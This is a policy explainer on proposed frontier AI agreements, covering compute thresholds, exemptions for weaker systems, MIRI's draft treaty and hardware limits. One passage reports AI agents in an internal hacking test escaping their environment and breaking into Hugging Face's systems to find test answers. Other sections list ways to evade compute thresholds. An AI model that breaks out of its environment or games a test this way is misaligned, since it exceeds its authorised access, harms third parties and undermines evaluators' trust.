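# Exempting less capable AI systems from frontier agreements, and the order in which commitments are made

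## What frontier agreements would limit, and where the proposals stand

A frontier agreement is an arrangement among AI developers, governments or both that limits or slows the development of the most capable AI systems. As of early December 2026, no binding international limit on AI training was in force. There were voluntary commitments by American companies, a new diplomatic channel between the United States and China, and several proposals, most made since July.

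The proposals differ in what they would limit. In *People must remain in control of the future*, the leaders of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, favour capability thresholds that no developer would cross before showing that its safeguards are good enough. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, would also limit speed. The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’* reports that he wants Congress to make developers wait 60 to 90 days before they use a new model to train the next one. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar go further with a bill to outlaw "superintelligent" AI, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*. All of them worry that people will lose control of such systems. Much of this worry is about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do more and more of the work of building their successors.

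### How developers make a large model

A large language model is a very long list of numbers, called parameters, that determine how a program turns one text into another. These numbers start out random. In the main training run, called pretraining, the developer gives the program an enormous body of text, cut into short pieces called tokens, and has it predict each token from the ones before. After every batch of predictions, an algorithm shifts each parameter slightly in the direction that would have improved them. Over trillions of tokens the errors shrink, and the model learns grammar, facts, programming languages and a good deal of reasoning, because all of these help with prediction. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) describes pretraining as the most expensive and time-consuming stage, and the one in which a model acquires its basic capabilities.

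After this stage, a model can continue text but is a poor assistant. Developers turn it into a product through post-training, in which they train it further on examples of good answers and by reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task, a person or a program scores the attempt, and an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Developers use post-training to make models polite and have them refuse dangerous requests, but also to make them much better at mathematics, programming and long tasks. Post-training can therefore raise capability a good deal without a new main training run.

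When the model is used after training, its parameters stay fixed and it computes an answer to each request. This also takes computing power, and models often answer better when allowed to compute for longer first. Many systems now run as agents, in which a surrounding program lets the model take actions over many steps, such as running code or opening websites.

A rule could apply at any of these stages. Most product regulation applies at release, when customers first get the product. But AI developers are important users of their own models and can apply them to their own research before release, which is why several current proposals also cover internal use and the training run.

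### Training compute

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, a single addition or multiplication of two numbers. For most language models a simple approximation gives the size of the main run:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

In the formula C ≈ 6ND, C is the training compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The six is the approximate number of operations per parameter per token, about two to make the prediction and about four to work out how the parameter should change. If a model uses only some of its parameters for each token, N counts only those. A hypothetical model with 500 billion parameters, trained on 10 trillion tokens, would need about 6 × (5 × 10^11) × 10^13 = 3 × 10^25 FLOP for its main training run.

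The hardware gives the same figure. Suppose a data centre has 10,000 chips, each with a peak speed of 10^15 operations a second, and that the chips achieve 40 per cent of that peak in practice. Together they perform 4 × 10^18 useful operations a second, so the run takes about 7.5 million seconds, or 87 days. This method matters for an agreement because an outsider who knows how many chips a company has, and how long they ran, can put an upper bound on the training compute without seeing the model.

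Training compute can serve as a guide to what a model can do. Researchers have found repeatedly, over many orders of magnitude, that a model's average prediction error falls smoothly and predictably as its developer adds compute, provided that parameters and data grow in proportion. Models that predict better also tend to do better on tests of knowledge, programming and reasoning. Compute has a large advantage for a regulator who wants to act in advance, because a developer can work it out before training begins but can measure capability only afterwards.

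Still, training compute is only a rough guide to capability. Prediction error falls regularly as compute increases, but its relation to any particular skill is much less regular, and nobody can tell from a FLOP count whether a model will be able to find security holes in software. Two companies that use the same compute can produce models of different quality because one has better data or methods. Methods also improve from year to year, so a given capability needs less compute than it used to. Post-training and longer computation when the model is used add capability that the compute figure for the main training run leaves out.

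### What "frontier" means

Frontier systems are the most capable models at a given date, whatever their size, and frontier companies are the few that make them. A model stays in the group only until a competitor or its own developer overtakes it. In November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. He called the delay very substantial in a race where the American frontier companies are "rarely more than a few months apart" (quoted in The Business Times). Because the gaps are so short, a list of frontier models drawn up in spring can be wrong by autumn, and a company outside the group can enter it with a single good training run. An agreement therefore needs a rule for deciding what belongs to the frontier, rather than a list of names.

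Some frontier models are also unreleased, so an agreement that covered only products on sale would miss them. *AI leaders beg* (2026), an Axios story reprinted by Ya Libnan, reports that on 30 November Anthropic disclosed that unreleased versions of its Claude models had found a new way to attack the mathematics behind new encryption standards, though experts noted that the attack needs impractical amounts of computing power. The story also cites earlier reporting that many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic think their companies' strongest internal models can no longer be safely released.

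### Pledges, laws and treaties

Three kinds of arrangement are in play, and people often run them together under the word "agreement".

A voluntary pledge is a promise by a company, made alone or with others. It needs no vote and can take effect the same day, but the company can drop it at any time, and only its reputation and the reactions of staff and customers discourage it from doing so. Competitors who make a joint pledge also face a legal difficulty, because competition law generally forbids rivals to agree to limit output. Amodei conceded in September that some forms of coordination useful for slowing down are "legally challenging" and would need government support.

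National law binds every company within a country's jurisdiction, including those that would never have volunteered. The European Union's AI Act and California's SB 53 already impose duties on developers of the largest models, mainly to assess and document risks and to report serious incidents, but neither caps how capable a model may be. In his second essay on the subject, Amodei argued for going beyond pledges because "the only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law". A national law would not make compliance universal, however, because an American statute can bind every American laboratory and still leave Chinese ones free.

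Treaties are meant to close that gap. A treaty binds states, which must then impose its terms on their own companies, and it usually needs a way to check that the other side has done so. One binding treaty on AI exists, the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, which opened for signature in September 2024. The United States, Britain and the European Union are among its signatories. It deals with human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and it does not limit training. No other treaty limits training either, and none seems close. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution judges an arms-control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future" in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. Governments can also reach a political understanding, in which leaders state a common intention without taking on a legal duty. Talks between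 the United States and China over AI have so far produced only such understandings.

### The July letter

A short statement called "Pacing the Frontier", which employees of the leading AI companies published on 28 July 2026, shaped the current debate. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, describes it as a request to the US government to help build tools that could slow AI development if that became necessary. The newsletter writer thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, counted 1,224 signatures a day after publication and noted that OpenAI and Anthropic had endorsed the text. The programmer Simon Willison later reported 1,324 signatures.

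According to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, the signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop technical and institutional tools that would let companies and countries slow down together, but they did not ask for a pause. They argue that the leading companies believe they are close to automating AI research, and that if they succeed, capabilities may grow faster than anyone's ability to understand or control the resulting systems. They also argue that every company and country is under pressure not to slow down on its own, since the others would carry on, and that the tools for slowing down together do not yet exist.

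Unusually for such a letter, the signatories included people who decide what their companies build. Amodei and several of Anthropic's other founders signed. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and its chief research officer, Mark Chen, also signed, along with Meta AI's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, and senior figures at Google DeepMind.

The signatories agreed on less than their number suggests. Joshua Achiam, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote beside his signature that he did not know what form the tools should take and hoped they would not grow excessive. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and possibly more harmful than helpful, but signed because he preferred a plan to a panicked reaction in a crisis. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wanted the laboratories to design the mechanisms voluntarily before the government stepped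 in. The letter is good evidence that many people inside the industry want the option of slowing down, but it offers little support for any particular scheme. Schulman's comment already shows that the signatories differ on who should move first.

### From September to December 2026

An incident earlier in July added to the letter's force. During an internal OpenAI test of hacking ability, AI agents escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, apparently to find the test's answers. On 12 September, Amodei cited this incident and the quickening pace of AI research as his reasons for speaking out. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) proposed three steps, ranging from outside evaluators within each company to coordination between governments, and insisted that pacing did not mean halting training. Sam Altman, OpenAI's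 chief executive, agreed within hours.

Late in September, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to open a channel for AI incidents and begin a regular exchange, which the White House calls the "Super Intelligence Dialogue". Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the dialogue was to meet by November. On 29 September, Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a two-page document on internal controls and outside audits. The accord is voluntary and, according to Infosecurity Magazine, creates no new regulatory requirements.

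Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that the two had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks includes this. Such an understanding also would not limit how anyone trains a model.

The companies' proposals became more specific in the same month. On 22 November Pachocki called on developers to accept common limits on capability, based partly on how well a model predicts text, and to stay below them until researchers can better understand and monitor AI behaviour. The Straits Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development* notes that he did not say where the first limit should lie or when it should begin. On 30 November Amodei (2026) outlined federal legislation in *We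 Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, and Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published their essay on limits a few hours later. The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called the same day for an international agreement on human control of AI. In 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* he names it the "Manchester Compact" and promises to pursue it through the G20, which Britain will chair in 2027.

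None of these proposals had become law by early December. Ya Libnan reported no new laws and no real enforcement in the eleven weeks since Amodei's first essay. The Democrats' victories in the November midterms have made legislation more likely, but Trump still opposes broad restrictions, and nobody has yet written the text of any limit.

Any frontier agreement will have to settle which AI systems are exempt and which companies commit first. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, objects that audits and evaluators are fixed costs that large laboratories can absorb and startups cannot. He also says Amodei's plan fails entirely for the many small custom models that businesses now use. Safety advocates reply that small models also carry risks, especially those that anyone can download and strip of their safeguards. On the order of commitments, OpenAI's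 leaders write that their company paused training of its most capable models in September "at a real competitive cost", without knowing whether other laboratories were holding to comparable standards. Because a company that pauses alone may lose ground to its rivals, each has reason to wait for the others to act first.

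## What an exemption is, and the argument for having one

An exemption frees someone from a duty that an agreement places on others. To state one exactly, a drafter has to specify who or what is exempt, from which duty, on what condition and until when. People most often leave out the duty. A model can be exempt from a ban and still have to appear in a register, so calling it "exempt" means little unless the duty is named. If the condition is a number, the value at which the duty begins is the exemption line. The line can apply to a training run, a finished model, a company or a stock of chips, and a developer may be below one line and above another.

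### Five kinds of exemption

In debates about AI, people use the word "exemption" for five different things. The EU's AI Act, for example, contains all five.

Some systems are outside an agreement's scope, so their developers have no obligations under it and need not even report that the systems exist. The Act's rules for general-purpose models, for example, do not cover a model that does only one narrow job. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission looks first at how much compute went into a model and whether it can generate language, images or video. But the rules can still exclude a large model that lacks generality or include a small one that does many things well. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), written at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposes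 a draft treaty with a simpler test, under which anyone may carry out a small enough training run without telling anybody.

A lower tier differs from an exemption because its members are inside the agreement but have fewer duties. Under the Act, every provider of a general-purpose model must document it, follow a copyright policy and summarise its training data. Only providers of models with "systemic risk" must also assess that risk, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. Scher and colleagues put a monitored band between the training they leave unrestricted and the training they ban. Developers in this band must report each run beforehand and get approval from both American and Chinese inspectors.

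A carve-out depends on what a system is for, or on the licence under which its developer releases it. The Act's best-known carve-out is for open-source models. Their providers need not keep technical documentation for the authorities, supply it to companies that build on the model, or appoint a representative in the EU. They must still adopt the copyright policy and publish the summary of training data. They lose the carve-out if they charge for the model or if it poses systemic risk. The carve-outs in Scher and colleagues' draft could go further, because its technical body could let developers of self-driving cars or medical technology train systems above the ban's threshold, under supervision.

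A grace period only postpones a duty. For example, providers whose general-purpose models were on the European market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

Finally, a waiver is a decision about a single case. The Act presumes that a model above its higher compute line poses systemic risk, but the provider may argue otherwise. The legal text, on the European Commission's *Article 52* page, allows this only "exceptionally" and requires substantiated arguments. If the Commission accepts them, the extra duties end when it informs the provider. If it rejects them, the duties apply from the moment the model met the line, so a provider gains nothing just by applying. Seeking a waiver may also require legal help that a start-up outside the scope would not need.

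### The argument for exempting weaker systems

The case for leaving weaker systems outside a frontier agreement comes down to four premises:

1. The harms that the agreement aims to prevent require highly capable systems.
2. Some measurable quantity separates highly capable systems from the rest.
3. Covering the systems below that line would cost more, in burden and inspection, than it would prevent.
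4. A narrow agreement wins more signatories than a broad one.

Therefore the agreement should leave systems below the line outside its limits.

If premises 1 and 2 held perfectly, premise 3 would be almost trivial, since covering harmless systems prevents no harm. In practice, some dangerous systems will fall below any line, and someone has to weigh the harm they might do against the burden of covering them. Premise 4 doesn't depend on the others, because an exemption that leaves some dangerous systems uncovered could still be worthwhile if it brought in a country that would otherwise stay out.

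Supporters often build premise 1 into their statement of the goal. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, published the week after the July letter, uses "pacing" to mean moderating when developers build AIs "above a specified capability level". The record up to 2025 fits the premise for general-purpose models. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law-journal article, notes that smaller general-purpose models had not yet posed extreme risks.

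Narrow scientific models complicate the argument for an exemption. The same article describes MegaSyn, a program that designs molecules for drug discovery. When its users once set it to favour toxicity instead of avoiding it, it proposed tens of thousands of molecules in less than six hours. These included known chemical agents and new compounds predicted to be at least as toxic. Someone would still have to make the compounds, but finding them did not require a frontier system. Such models also need little training. DeepMind's AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, used very little compute by the standards of frontier language models.

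This does not refute premise 1 for an agreement solely about loss of control, because a program that ranks molecules is not going to escape human control. It does refute the premise for an agreement that also covers chemical and biological weapons, so the drafters of such an agreement need a second, lower compute threshold for these models. President Biden's executive order on AI, which Trump has since revoked, set one for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, at a thousandth of its general threshold. But an inspector may find it hard to verify how much of a model's training data was biological, and nobody has settled how much should count when the data are mixed. In some fields, the necessary compute may be so small that no threshold is practical. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for outside assessment of the leading companies, would "possibly" cover particularly dangerous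 narrow systems.

A compute threshold can also wrongly cover a large model that only drives cars, which is why Scher and colleagues need their carve-outs. Their threshold would still exempt a small but dangerous chemistry model.

One difficulty for Premise 2 is that developers can measure capability only after training. Scher and colleagues write that they would rather limit capability directly, and that they use training compute because it is available. But training compute can be a poor guide to capability. *Beyond Training* (2026) finds that the American, European and British compute thresholds all ignore the computation a model does in use. It also cites work by Pistillo and Villalobos on four ways to reach frontier capability below a training-compute threshold: fine-tuning a smaller model, reusing parts of existing models, expanding a model, and letting a model compute for unusually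 long when it answers. Pachocki proposes a measure based on how well a model predicts text, but Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic's models split words into more tokens, so a naive per-token measure would place them closer to a limit than OpenAI's.

The usual reply is that the measure need not be exact because it is only a filter. Models above the threshold are tested further, and the results determine what happens next. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* takes this view, and *Beyond Training* also accepts compute as a useful first screen.

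This works well for laws that require tests and reports, but less well for a frontier agreement, which would use its line as a ban. A developer whose harmless model is caught by a ban loses the model, rather than the few weeks of testing that a filter would require. The monitored band partly addresses this problem, because inspectors can see what models just below the ban can do, and the technical body can then move the line. So premise 2 is true enough to decide whom to inspect, but it is a much weaker basis for deciding what to prohibit.

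### Hobbyists and the cost of covering everyone

Premise 3 compares two quantities. Let *p* be the chance that one system of a given class causes the harm, *H* the size of the harm, *e* the share of it that inspection would prevent, and *c* the cost per system to the developer and the inspectors together. Covering the class is worthwhile when

e × p × H > c

Suppose, with invented figures, that each system has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a trillion dollars of damage. The expected damage is then $1 million per system. If inspecting a system costs $200,000, exempting it is better when inspection would prevent a tenth of the expected damage, and covering it is better when inspection would prevent half.

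The obvious objection is that *H* may be enormous. Scher and colleagues think superintelligence could kill everyone, and they call even a 10 per cent chance of that unacceptable. If *H* is that large, a tiny *p* would justify coverage, and the argument seems to require inspecting every laptop.

It does not, because *e* also shrinks with the size of the system. Scher and colleagues think a data centre with 100,000 AI chips is easy to find, and that one with 10,000 probably is too. They are unsure about one with 1,000, and they expect the search to become quite difficult below 100. An agency that spent its time searching garages would also have fewer people left for the data centres.

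Their draft therefore exempts any group of chips no more powerful than 16 H100s, the Nvidia chips it uses as a yardstick. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so a hobbyist will not exceed the limit by accident. Used efficiently, they would take about a week to reach the amount of training that must be reported and two years to reach the amount that is banned. Someone with 16 chips could break the reporting rule in the second week, probably unnoticed, but would find it very hard to train a prohibited model, and the drafters accept the smaller breach. They also expect better methods to make dangerous capability possible on home computers eventually, which is one reason their draft restricts research as well as training. Without the restriction on research, the exemption for hobbyists would be much harder to defend.

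The other part of *c* falls on developers. *Frontier AI Auditing* warns that small start-ups unable to undergo even a light audit might give up launching products. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) compares this with American wage law, which exempts businesses with less than $500,000 in annual revenue from certain record-keeping. Regulators also have a burden, which grows quickly as the threshold is lowered. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* counts over 200 models that used more than 10^23 FLOP, up from only two in 2017. Premise 3 looks sound for hobbyists and small general-purpose models, but doubtful for narrow models in chemistry and biology, where *p* may be much higher.

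### Who would sign

Since no frontier agreement exists, premise 4 is supported only by reasoning. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, argues that international rules can focus on five to ten of the world's biggest companies. Most countries have no such company, so they would give up little by joining.

But the United States and China have to sign, and both have developers above any plausible exemption threshold. Exempting weaker systems does not loosen the limit for either country, and it may discourage them from signing if they expect exempt rivals to gain on them. Scher and colleagues estimate that a deal between the two without global enforcement would last only until the next closest country caught up, probably a couple of years.

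A drafter can meet much of this objection by exempting systems rather than countries. In Scher and colleagues' draft, every party bans large training runs on its territory, even if nobody there could carry one out. Such a country loses nothing it has now, and developers can't escape the rules by moving their data centres there. Belfield would add an incentive by letting only countries with certified regulation import the most advanced chips. Premise 4 is therefore plausible for an exemption that covers small systems everywhere, but an exemption for small countries would encourage the relocation that other countries fear.

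### Large firms and small ones

People also disagree about whom frontier rules serve, because of the burden the rules impose. Some supporters of open models have a complaint similar to David Sacks's about the fixed cost of audits. Xataka, a Spanish technology site, argued in September that almost everything in Amodei's plan is easy for a closed laboratory and impossible for an open one. A closed laboratory controls every copy of its model and can certify how the model behaves, but once a developer publishes a model's parameters, anyone can remove the safeguards. Xataka also objects to letting American frontier laboratories coordinate under an antitrust exemption, because France's Mistral would then have to obey limits it had no part in setting. It sees competition from open models as a motive for the plan. By its figures, the best open models are three to six months behind the closed ones,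 and China's DeepSeek V4 Flash costs 150 times less than GPT-5.5 per token of output.

Belfield comes to the opposite conclusion about who bears the cost. He argues that no start-up, academic group or open-source group can pay for a frontier training run, so rules on such runs fall on the largest technology companies and their partners. Compliance costs them a small fraction of what they spend on development. He grants that his scheme would make much less sense if better methods made frontier training cheap.

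Both sides rely on the same arithmetic. If an audit costs $2 million, it adds 0.2 per cent to the cost of a billion-dollar training run and 20 per cent to the cost of a ten-million-dollar one. Without an exemption, the small developer therefore bears a hundred times the burden in proportion to its budget. If audits are required only for training runs that cost at least $100 million, the small developer pays nothing. California's SB 1047, which was vetoed, included a $100 million minimum for training costs.

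So an exemption answers Sacks on small firms, but it does little to address Xataka's complaint about developers close behind the leaders. A laboratory a few months behind the frontier will soon be subject to any limit that applies there, and the EU's relief for open-source models also excludes those that pose systemic risk. An exemption mostly protects makers of applications and small custom models, who are probably not the rivals that the leading laboratories fear.

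A cap on capability, unlike an audit, stops the leading companies first, so a company that only wanted to keep competitors out would have little reason to ask for one. This weakens the charge of self-interest, but much depends on how the cap treats existing models. Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models, as of mid-2025, that used more compute than their ban would allow, and their draft lets people keep using them. Newcomers could not lawfully train models to match these. They could use the existing models whose parameters are public, but the owners of the closed models would keep their advantage for as long as the ban lasted.

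### A privileged international body

Some proposals would exempt the strongest developer instead of the weakest. Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, propose that a single international consortium build advanced AI while its member states impose a moratorium on everyone else, with an exception for narrow models. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* also favours a monopoly held by an international project, modelled on the satellite organisation Intelsat. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI that can do roughly any intellectual work a person can.

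Opponents of an exemption for the consortium pose a dilemma. If the line is so low that crossing it is surely safe, every country will want to cross it for its own important projects, and none has a good reason to leave this to the consortium. If the line is so high that nobody can be sure crossing it is safe, the consortium cannot safely cross it either, because an AI that escapes control is dangerous whoever built it. A ban that applies to everyone is also easier to defend politically than one that exempts the consortium. An exemption for weak systems avoids the dilemma because it applies to everyone and permits only what its drafters believe to be harmless.

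The dilemma is persuasive, but it assumes that safety depends only on where the line is drawn. There could be a range of capabilities that a careful developer can handle safely and a hurried one cannot. Hausenloy and colleagues describe their consortium as safety-focused and highly secure, and a body without competitors could test its systems without rushing. The exemption makes sense only within that range, and its defenders would have to show that the range exists and where it ends. Forethought also wants the project to keep the leading country from becoming a dictatorship, a political danger that the dilemma does not address.

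Scher and colleagues initially exempt nobody of this kind. Their plan lists a globally monitored development project and a years-long record of success in solving alignment problems among the possible conditions for lifting the restrictions.

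## Drawing the line by training compute

Training compute is the usual measure for an exemption line. It tracks capability only roughly, but a developer knows the figure before training begins. Scher and colleagues wrote their draft treaty at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement*, which defends the treaty's thresholds, gives two further reasons for using compute. A developer chooses the size of a training run, so it is less likely to cross a compute line by accident than a capability line. Compute also tracks cost. A run of 10^24 FLOP costs about $1 million, so at the same prices a run of 10^22 FLOP costs about $10,000 and a run of 10^27 FLOP about $1 billion.

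### Counting the operations

The approximation C ≈ 6 × N × D, with N parameters and D training tokens, gives these figures for three hypothetical models:

- 8 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens: 6 × (8 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) = 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP
- 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens: 6 × (70 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) = 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP
- 405 billion parameters and 15.6 trillion tokens: 6 × (405 × 10^9) × (15.6 × 10^12) = 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

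Scher and colleagues propose banning training above 10^24 FLOP and monitoring it above 10^22. Under their draft, the developer of the 8-billion-parameter model would need approval from inspectors, and the other two runs would be illegal. If the ban instead began at 10^27, the highest threshold anyone has proposed, all three runs would be legal, and the 405-billion-parameter model would use less than 4% of the permitted compute.

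The formula can also be used to calculate how large a model a limit permits. With 15 trillion training tokens, a limit of 10^24 FLOP allows about 11 billion parameters, and 10^27 allows about 11 trillion. A developer can fit more parameters under a given limit by training on fewer tokens, but the model then learns less from the data.

Since the formula covers only the main run, a drafter has to decide what else to count. Scher and colleagues define a training run as any process that optimises a model's parameters, including fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, and large searches over training settings if those searches update parameters. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill on federal oversight of frontier developers, adds the compute of later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning to that of the original run. On one reading, a small company that modifies someone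 else's very large model would have all of the original run's compute counted toward its own total. Under the bill, a Commerce Department official would define which modifications are substantial enough to matter.

Number formats also complicate the count. AI chips can calculate with 16-bit numbers, or roughly twice as fast with less precise 8-bit numbers. Scher and colleagues would count both the operations performed and their equivalent in 16-bit operations, and use the higher figure. Switching to 8-bit arithmetic therefore shortens training but doesn't lower the count.

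Both definitions may leave out some computation. In one form of distillation, a developer has a large model write the training text for a small one, and the large model's operations do not themselves optimise the small model's parameters. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, lists this among the ways to evade a compute threshold, along with splitting a run across reporting boundaries. Ansari also finds that the European, American and British arrangements all rely on compute figures that developers report themselves. Nvidia's H100 chips already contain counters that track operations, but Ansari considers them weak protection against cheating because Nvidia designed them for finding faults and software can access them.

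### The proposed international lines

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for controlling frontier AI through its hardware. Four of them set a compute line, and the other four deal mainly with verification and don't specify a number. The four that set a line are the draft by Scher and colleagues; *A Narrow Path* (2025) by Andrea Miotti and colleagues; *Keep the Future Human* (2025) by Anthony Aguirre; and the plan for a "pause button" in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) by Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues. The table gives their lines as Koopmanschap and Barten list them. A dash means the comparison lists no line of that kind.

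| Proposal | Training banned above | Monitoring or licensing begins at | Hardware banned above | Hardware monitored or licensed from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 FLOP (10^23 for post-training) | 10^22 FLOP | – | 16 H100 chips |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 FLOP | – | – | – |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 10^19 FLOP per second | 10^17 FLOP per second |
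| Aguirre | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 10^20 FLOP per second | 10^18 FLOP per second |

The proposals are further apart than their strict limits alone suggest. Scher and colleagues' ban begins at a tenth of the compute at which Miotti and Aguirre would start to require a licence. A developer who trained the 70-billion-parameter model described above would violate Scher and colleagues' ban but would not need a licence under either of the other two proposals.

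The figure for Al Ramiah and colleagues is less firm than the others. When they introduce compute thresholds, they cite 10^25 as a ceiling that regulatory proposals often use to trigger closer scrutiny, which is weaker than a ban. However, Koopmanschap lists it as their strict limit, and he co-authored both papers, so his description is some evidence that they meant it that way.

### Why MIRI chose 10^24

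MIRI points out that nobody knows how much compute it takes to train a superintelligence, or a system that can do AI research on its own. Forecasts of a model's prediction error are hard to translate into predictions of what the model can do, and they assume that methods and data stay fixed, when both are improving quickly. MIRI thinks solid predictions might become possible during a halt that actually stopped these improvements.

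A line that is too low leaves a lot of useful AI unbuilt, while one that is too high might allow a system that nobody can contain. MIRI considers the second mistake far worse. It compares the situation to driving through fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance, where the right decision is to brake. This is a good argument for a low line, but it supports 10^23 FLOP just as well as 10^24.

The threshold is based on existing models. In late 2025, when MIRI was writing, several models close to the frontier had used only slightly more than 10^24 FLOP in training: DeepSeek-V3 about 3 × 10^24, DeepSeek-R1 about 4 × 10^24 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10^24. MIRI believed that even the strongest models of the time were not yet dangerous in the way that concerned it, but might be close. AI companies had begun to say that they could not rule out their models giving novices substantial help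 with biological and chemical weapons, and there were anecdotes of AI speeding up research inside the laboratories. MIRI is especially wary of automated AI research because restrictions on research would be harder to verify if many people could automate it.

MIRI imagines the agreement taking effect in one to two years, and cites an estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls about threefold a year. At that rate, a run of 10^24 FLOP would match a present-day run of 3 × 10^24 FLOP after one year, and one of 9 × 10^24 FLOP after two. A new model trained at the limit could then match or exceed DeepSeek-R1. The ban is therefore less severe than it looks, since it would hold new models somewhere near the level of late 2025. MIRI suspects that progress is faster than this estimate, which would weaken the limit further.

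The main argument for a higher line was enforcement, because a run of 10^26 FLOP on 100,000 chips is much easier to detect than one of 10^24 FLOP on 1,000 chips. MIRI recognised this but gave it little weight. It admits that it is gambling that 10^24 FLOP, with the methods and data available when the agreement begins, is not enough to train a superintelligence.

### Post-training and the monitored band

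The lower limit of 10^23 FLOP for post-training mainly targets models that already exist. Scher and colleagues accept that nobody can stop people from using models whose parameters are public, but they think it is feasible to stop people from making large modifications to them. Their draft therefore counts any further training of a model made before the agreement as post-training, whatever the method. Otherwise a developer could lawfully take a published model trained with 4 × 10^24 FLOP and add almost 10^24 more.

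By the formula, 10^23 FLOP would let a developer train the 70-billion-parameter model on about another 240 billion tokens (1.6 per cent of its original data), or the 8-billion-parameter model on about another 2 trillion (14 per cent). The limit is thus stricter for large models, which is what the drafters should want if large models are the dangerous ones. In reinforcement learning, however, the model also uses compute to produce the attempts that are then scored, so the formula overstates how much training the limit allows. MIRI acknowledges that the gain from post-training is also much harder to predict than the gain from a larger main run. One could therefore defend a figure several times higher or lower than 10^23.

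Because the draft sets the limit for each run, a developer might avoid it by dividing a large modification into several runs that each stay below 10^23. The draft could close this loophole by applying the limit to the total post-training on a given model, much as the FRONTIER Act adds later training to the original total.

Scher and colleagues started the monitored band at 10^22 FLOP because models trained with that much compute have so far appeared harmless and a hobbyist would not use that much by mistake. The treaty's technical body could also test models in the band to see whether a given amount of compute is producing more capability than before.

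Inspectors would check the methods used in training runs as well as their size. Above 10^22 FLOP, developers could use only techniques on an approved list, so any other technique would be a sign of forbidden research. Inspectors would not check runs below 10^22 FLOP, so MIRI is also betting that even someone with illicit new methods could not train a superintelligence with so little compute.

The claim about hobbyists is sound for people who own their chips but weaker for people who rent them. If 10^24 FLOP costs about a million dollars, 10^22 costs about $10,000, which a university group or a well-paid enthusiast could afford. But the draft would require large groups of chips to be in monitored facilities, so such a customer would probably learn of the reporting rule before breaking it.

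### The hardware line

A compute line defines which training runs are forbidden, but inspectors cannot see a run on chips they don't know about. Scher and colleagues' draft therefore requires any group of chips larger than 16 H100s to be in a declared and monitored facility, so that an illegal run on undeclared chips would be too slow to be worth trying.

An H100 can perform 989 × 10^12 operations a second with 16-bit numbers. Sixteen of them have a peak speed of 1.58 × 10^16 operations a second, and at 40 per cent of that peak they achieve about 6.3 × 10^15. The time to reach each line follows by division:

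- 10^22 FLOP: 1.58 × 10^6 seconds, or about 18 days
- 10^24 FLOP: 1.58 × 10^8 seconds, or about five years

Scher and colleagues estimate shorter times, a week and two years, because they assume faster 8-bit arithmetic and 50 per cent utilisation. MIRI notes that a two-year run would be unprecedented and that someone might detect it.

The ban on large post-training runs is much easier to break. Sixteen H100s would reach 10^23 FLOP in about six months at 40 per cent utilisation, or in ten weeks on the drafters' assumptions. A person with half a million dollars of undeclared hardware could download a strong open-weight model and illegally modify it within a year. Limited memory makes this somewhat harder. A 405-billion-parameter model takes up 810 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, and sixteen H100s have 1,280 gigabytes in total. Retraining all the parameters needs several times the memory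 that storing them does, so it would not fit, but methods that adjust only a small share of them might.

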